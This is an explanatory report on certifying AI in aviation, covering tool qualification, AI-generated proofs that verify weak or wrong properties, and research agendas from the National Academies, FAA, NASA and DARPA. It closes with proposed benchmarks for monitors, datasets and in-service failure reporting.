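Each arrangement gives a different kind of guarantee. A sound deterministic check gives a guarantee that covers every output it accepts. A statistical check's guarantee covers only one version of the AI and one kind of work, so engineers must repeat the check when either changes. Human approval establishes who is responsible, but people tend to trust automated advice too much, and Tan warns that a recorded signature doesn't make the document correct.

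A second language model is a poor substitute for these checks. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models that found their errors were substantially correlated. Larger and more accurate models agreed on wrong answers even when different companies had built them.

The aviation standard DO-330 already sets rules for software tools. If developers use a tool to replace or shorten a required activity and nobody verifies its output, they must *qualify* the tool, which means showing that it works reliably for its purpose. The rigour required depends on the software's level and on the harm the tool could do. A code generator can put an error into the aircraft, so it needs stricter qualification than a test tool, which can only fail to detect one.

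If a language model writes code and engineers review and test it as usual, they don't have to qualify the model. If the model writes a proof and a checker examines it, engineers may have to qualify the checker, which is a much smaller job. But if the model reviews requirements in place of people, they have to qualify the model itself. That would be extremely difficult, because they would again face unbounded inputs, unknown training data and changing versions.

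Regulators have said little about this use of AI. Stoppa, Katabathula and Frank (2025), in *Evaluation of an AI-aided Document Framework for Certification*, found that European guidance concentrated on AI in service and did not yet cover AI used in development that must comply with certification requirements. They are building a database of regulations to support tools that trace requirements and find gaps in the evidence, but they report no measurements of how well such tools work. They also doubt that industry will seriously adopt language models until it has aviation-specific ways to evaluate them.

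Tan tried his framework on the structural analysis of a wing spar, which he divided into 17 units. An AI system wrote the program that generated the spar's geometry, and the result passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt. The calculated stresses also looked acceptable, but there was too little evidence that they would stay the same in a finer computer model, so the procedure sent the question to an engineer instead of recording a pass. This was a single demonstration by the framework's author, and it involved no flight software.

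### Proofs of the wrong property

A proof checker confirms that the code has the stated property, but not that the property is the one the aircraft needs. Suppose an AI system writes the landing-gear warning software and proves that the horn never sounds when the gear is down. A program that never sounds the horn at all also has this property, so the checker would accept a proof of it.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI-generated code passes verification without stating what its result should be. They reproduced an earlier method for generating verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7 on simple programming problems. On one set, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs stated anything about what the result should be, and only 1.9% referred to a separate specification. The earlier method never asked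 the model for such statements, so the figures are better evidence of how misleading a "verified" label can be than of the model's ability.

Their own method does require a link to a specification, but between 11 and 15% of the programs it verified still failed hidden tests, probably in many cases because the specification was too weak. On problems from VeriContest, where it had to write the specification, the code and the proof, it succeeded in 7.8% of attempts. This result isn't directly comparable with the complete set of proofs for the same benchmark, because the models and the amount of effort differed, but it suggests that writing the proof is no longer the hardest part.

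Anthropic's bug experiment separates the two tasks more cleanly. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the code containing each of the 21 bugs. In half the trials, they also told it which rule the code was supposed to follow.

| Method | Bugs found when the model had to infer the rule | Bugs found when researchers supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Informal proofs of correctness | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
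| Automated testing with random inputs | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

Models are getting better at inferring the rule. When reviewing code without being given the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. The models probably remembered some of the bugs, but among the nine that no model recalled, the number found still rose from zero to one to five, as Help Net Security reports.

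However, a rule inferred from code describes what the programmers meant. If they set the landing-gear horn to sound below 500 feet, but the crew needs the warning at 800, a model that reads the code will infer 500 and prove that the horn follows that rule. To find the mistake, somebody has to know how long a crew needs to lower the gear.

Engineers can catch some bad properties by testing them against outputs known to be good or bad. The property proved for the horn would fail such a test because it accepts silence at 300 feet with the gear up, but someone has to think of including that case. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, reports the same limit in the start-ups now selling AI verification, including one co-founded by Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex. Somebody must write the formal specification before the AI can prove anything, and designers can't anticipate everything that real users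 will do.

### The work that remains

Making proofs easier to produce therefore leaves most of the validation work to be done. People still have to determine which failures matter, what the crew will notice, how accurate the sensors are, and whether the operational design domain matches the routes the airline flies. AI can draft the documents that record these judgments and point out omissions, but no automatic checker can confirm that they are right, so an expert has to study them.

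The work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much time it can save. Suppose code, tests and proofs take 60% of the effort on a project, while requirements, hazard analysis and expert review take the other 40%. If AI makes the first group ten times faster, the total falls to 46% of what it was. Even if AI did that work instantly, the other 40% would remain, and it might grow if experts had more drafts to read.

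For the landing aid, AI could soon greatly reduce the work needed to prove that the monitor, the image-processing code and the program that runs the network meet their specifications, but it would not supply the missing specification for the trained network.

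## Which research would narrow the gap

Several organisations have published plans for research on the missing specifications and the other problems described so far. The plans overlap, but they are based on different explanations of the delay, and few include criteria for success.

### The National Academies' ten gaps

The broadest research agenda is in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering. Open Philanthropy, a private grant-maker, paid for the study. The committee concentrated on systems such as automated cars, medical robots and the power grid, but most of its agenda applies to aircraft too.

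The committee blames much of the delay on a split between two professions. Machine-learning researchers mostly try to raise a component's benchmark score and seldom write specifications or analyse failures. Safety engineers expect components they can trace and interpret. To illustrate the gap, the committee compares the 97% accuracy of a leading image classifier with the error rate of one in a billion that it considers a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The two figures aren't comparable, because the first is per image and aviation's one in a billion is per flight hour. Even so, the committee is right that a better classifier won't be enough without a system designed to catch its mistakes.

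The agenda has ten research gaps, which fall into four groups:

- data, with tools for specifying what a model needs to learn from, and public benchmark datasets;
- training, with algorithms that cope with changing conditions, ways to stop a model from learning coincidences, and explanations that don't take so much labour;
- uncertainty, with general methods for a model to state how unsure it is, and for engineers to correct those statements;
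- checking, with proofs for larger networks, tests of whole systems throughout their lives, and safety measures specific to each task.

For a simple classifier, an existing method of quantifying uncertainty gives a set of possible labels that is guaranteed to contain the right one 99% of the time. No general equivalent exists for complicated outputs, such as the future paths of several other aircraft.

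The National Academies' list of research gaps begins with data. The committee also wants researchers to redesign learned components so that their accuracy holds throughout the operational domain. It doesn't rank the gaps or give targets, dates or costs for them.

### The 2045 vision and Assured Autonomy

Boeing and NASA's *2022 Autonomy Verification & Validation Workshop* describes their project to work out what verification future air services would need by 2045. Collins Aerospace, GE Research and three universities joined the team, and the FAA supplied advisers. The team expected people to move from controlling aircraft to supervising them, and much of verification to move from the design office into the aircraft, so monitoring in flight is central to the plan. The results were meant to guide NASA's funding.

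According to *Autonomy Verification & Validation Roadmap and Vision 2045*, from the University of Texas's Center for Autonomy, the finished report proposes a path for researchers from several disciplines. The deliverables in the 2022 project plan were a list of technologies, a map from technologies to services, and a study of certification gaps, but the plan set no measurable goal for any of the technologies.

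The FAA's outside advisers welcomed this work but thought it addressed a different question. *Roadmap to AI/ML in Aviation at the FAA* (Pham, 2023) quotes their view that AI and autonomy are separate portfolios. They wanted to know the order in which the FAA would release guidance on systems of different criticality, different sources of training data, and updates to models already in service.

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme funded tools and demonstrations, including the TaxiNet monitors that coped with deliberately bad networks. The National Academies credit the programme with "a pivotal role" in advancing verification, although in the same chapter they call current proof methods "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models. The programme showed that monitors and proofs can work on narrow tasks, but it did not produce a general method that a manufacturer could take to a regulator.

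### The FAA's research plan

The FAA organises its plan around three *overarching properties*. Intent means the stated behaviour is what the aircraft needs, correctness means the system behaves as stated, and innocuity means anything else it does is harmless. In 2023, Pham assigned research on the first two to universities and research on the third to joint government work on run-time assurance.

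The FAA set dates for several studies:

| Study | Due |
|---|---|
| Compare training methods | End of 2024 |
| Collect examples of unexpected behaviour | End of 2025 |
| Assess tests of whole systems that treat the model as a black box | End of 2025 |
| Evaluate a digital twin as a monitor in operation | End of 2025 |
| Assess numerical methods for analysing a model's performance | Mid-2026 |
| Evaluate proposed standards for verifying AI algorithms in software | No date |

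These are deadlines for reports, so a team can meet them by finishing its assessment of a method on time, whether or not the method works.

The FAA also lists questions that a run-time assurance study should answer. One is why engineers wouldn't use the backup all the time if it can guarantee safety. The usual answer is that the backup can stop or climb but can't complete the flight.

### Different explanations of the delay

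All these plans include monitoring in operation and better evidence about complete systems. An industry group that included the FAA and NASA had reached a similar position by 2020. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020) reports that the group found little research on safety assurance and concluded that simple monitors could keep a learned system safe enough if they caught bad behaviour quickly.

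Research priorities differ because organisations explain the gap differently. The National Academies think the necessary discipline doesn't exist yet, so they would change how researchers build and test models. The FAA sees a shortage of experience, so it would start with low-risk projects. NASA and Boeing identified research needs by starting from services that today's methods can't support, while DARPA treated the problem as a lack of working tools. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a workshop linked to a US National Science Foundation programme, also calls for new theory, methods and tools.

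Five projects would test these diagnoses and produce useful evidence. The assurance levels in the table are estimates based on the methods and arithmetic in earlier sections.

| Project | Who could run it | Data needed | Level it might unlock | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared datasets | EASA and the FAA, with manufacturers | Images with known positions, from many airports and seasons | C | Access to data, and no theory of completeness |
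| Scored failure-rate estimates | An independent laboratory and an airline | Shadow operations with a record of right answers | C | Agreement to reveal failures |
| Blind tests of monitors | NASA or the US Air Force | Incident reports and test flights | B, given an independent sensor | Money, and no theory of unknown hazards |
| Proofs that reach the flight computer | Universities, NASA and an avionics manufacturer | Measured winds, delays and sensor errors | A or B, for networks with few inputs | Money for small networks, theory for cameras |
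| In-service reporting | Regulators and airlines | Outputs, overrides and missed hazards | C, and part of a case for B | Agreement |

### Datasets with deliberate gaps

The National Academies want public datasets that divide a task into scenarios and state how much harm a mistake could do in each. Let $p_s$ be the share of operations in scenario $s$, $m_s$ the chance of a mistake there and $h_s$ the harm. Developers would then have to show that

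$$\sum_s p_s\,m_s\,h_s \le \text{tolerance}$$

for every plausible mix of scenarios. Suppose the landing aid misplaces the runway on 1 in 10,000 approaches in clear conditions and 1 in 100 over snow. An airline with snow on 1% of its approaches would get about two errors in 10,000, but one with snow on 20% would get about 21. This is the closest the committee comes to a measurable goal, though it leaves the tolerance open.

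Such a dataset could also test ways of measuring coverage, since MLEAP found none good enough to use alone. The organisers could make five versions, each missing different conditions, and train a network of the same kind on each. Teams that didn't know what was missing would rank the versions by how well they expected the networks to perform at a secret set of airports. Random guessing would get the order right once in 120 attempts on average. A method that repeatedly got it right would be useful evidence at level C, although it could still miss conditions absent from the secret airports.

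Companies that won't share images could let an independent laboratory run the tests on their premises and publish only the scores.

### Failure-rate estimates checked against later flights

Estimates of failure rates depend on assumptions, such as that images are independent or that a simulator is realistic, and only later flights can fully test these assumptions. In a benchmark for these estimates, each team would examine a frozen network and give a range that it was 90% confident contained the network's failure rate in service. An airline would then run the network in shadow operations while a laboratory counted the failures.

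A well-calibrated team should be right about 18 times over 20 networks. If the pass mark were 16, that team would pass about 96% of the time, while a team whose ranges were right only half the time would pass less than 1% of the time. Both figures hold only if the results are independent, so the networks shouldn't all fly the same routes in the same weather.

Fleet size limits which failure rates this benchmark can check. Estimating a rate reasonably well takes about ten failures. At one failure in 100,000 hours, 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would produce ten in about four months. At the level B limit of one in 10 million hours, the same fleet would need about 33 years. Showing that a method works at the higher rate wouldn't show that it works at the lower one, because rarer failures can have different causes.

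### Monitors and hazards chosen by other people

Designers who test a monitor on faults they planted themselves learn little about the faults they overlooked. A separate team that doesn't share the designers' assumptions should choose the hazards after the designers have frozen the monitor. Integrated teams may still be best for building the monitor. Kerianne Hobbs of the Air Force Research Laboratory told Aviation Week's *Agility Matters* (2024) that such teams are the most effective for technical development.

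The testers should concentrate on situations in which the network has already made a dangerous mistake, because

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{network fails}) \times P(\text{monitor misses} \mid \text{network fails})$$

They would then measure the last term directly, without assuming that the two fail independently. They should also count needless interventions, since a monitor that always stops the aircraft would never miss anything.

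If the monitor caught all of 30 independently chosen kinds of hazard, engineers could be 95% confident that it would catch at least 90% of the kinds those testers might choose. To show a miss rate of at most one in 1,000 with the same confidence, it would have to catch all of about 3,000 kinds. Blind tests are therefore much better at exposing a shared weakness than at ruling one out. A case for level B would still need a design argument that the two fail independently.

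### Proofs that reach the flight computer

Researchers could prove that one small function, such as collision avoidance with five inputs, is safe as installed. The proof would cover the aircraft's motion, sensor errors and delays, and rounding in the flight computer's arithmetic.

A separate program would check the proof. Engineers would then run millions of cases on the actual computer, especially cases close to the proven limits, and look for outputs outside those limits. Finally, they would record winds, delays and other aircraft's turns on real flights. If those measurements often fell outside the ranges assumed in the proof, the proof might be correct but of little use for that operation.

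Neural networks that process camera images also need new theory. The National Academies suggest using image generators, like those in the taxiing proofs, to represent changes in conditions such as weather. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop roadmap, also emphasizes vision and predicts that proof, simulation and testing will be needed together.

Space agencies could try such a proof first, since they usually accept their own software. NASA, ESA and the French and German space agencies contributed to the Inter-Agency GNC V&V Working Group's *Looking to the Future* (2024), a call to action on verifying advanced guidance and control algorithms.

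More money would help. The New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, proposes $80 million to $100 million over five years for a US institute on neuro-symbolic AI, which combines learned networks with explicit rules. That is around 50 times MLEAP's budget. Explicit rules could give a solver more to check, but people would still have to make sure the rules were correct.

### Evidence from low-risk service

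The FAA's incremental approach assumes that experience with low-risk uses will help regulators judge more critical ones. A reporting system could test that assumption. Aircraft would record the model's version, its outputs and any crew overrides, and some would carry an extra sensor to reveal hazards that both the model and the crew missed.

Before a system moved to a more critical use, regulators would use these records to predict its failure rate there. The system would then run in shadow operations to test the prediction. Regulators would have grounds to count low-risk service as part of the evidence if such predictions were repeatedly close. Repeated errors would mean that the incremental approach provided engineering experience but little statistical support.

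A year without failures on 1,000 aircraft would support a claim of about one failure per million hours. That rate is ten times lower than the level C limit but ten times higher than the level B limit. The claim would also apply to only one version of the model, and no accepted rule exists for how much of the old evidence still counts after retraining.

Setting up most of the reporting system requires agreement more than new theory. Companies would have to reveal failures to regulators and perhaps to competitors. NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots is a precedent. It collects reports of mistakes while protecting the people who send them. Regulators would need to settle the terms before the first products enter service, since nobody can later record the hazards that early systems missed.
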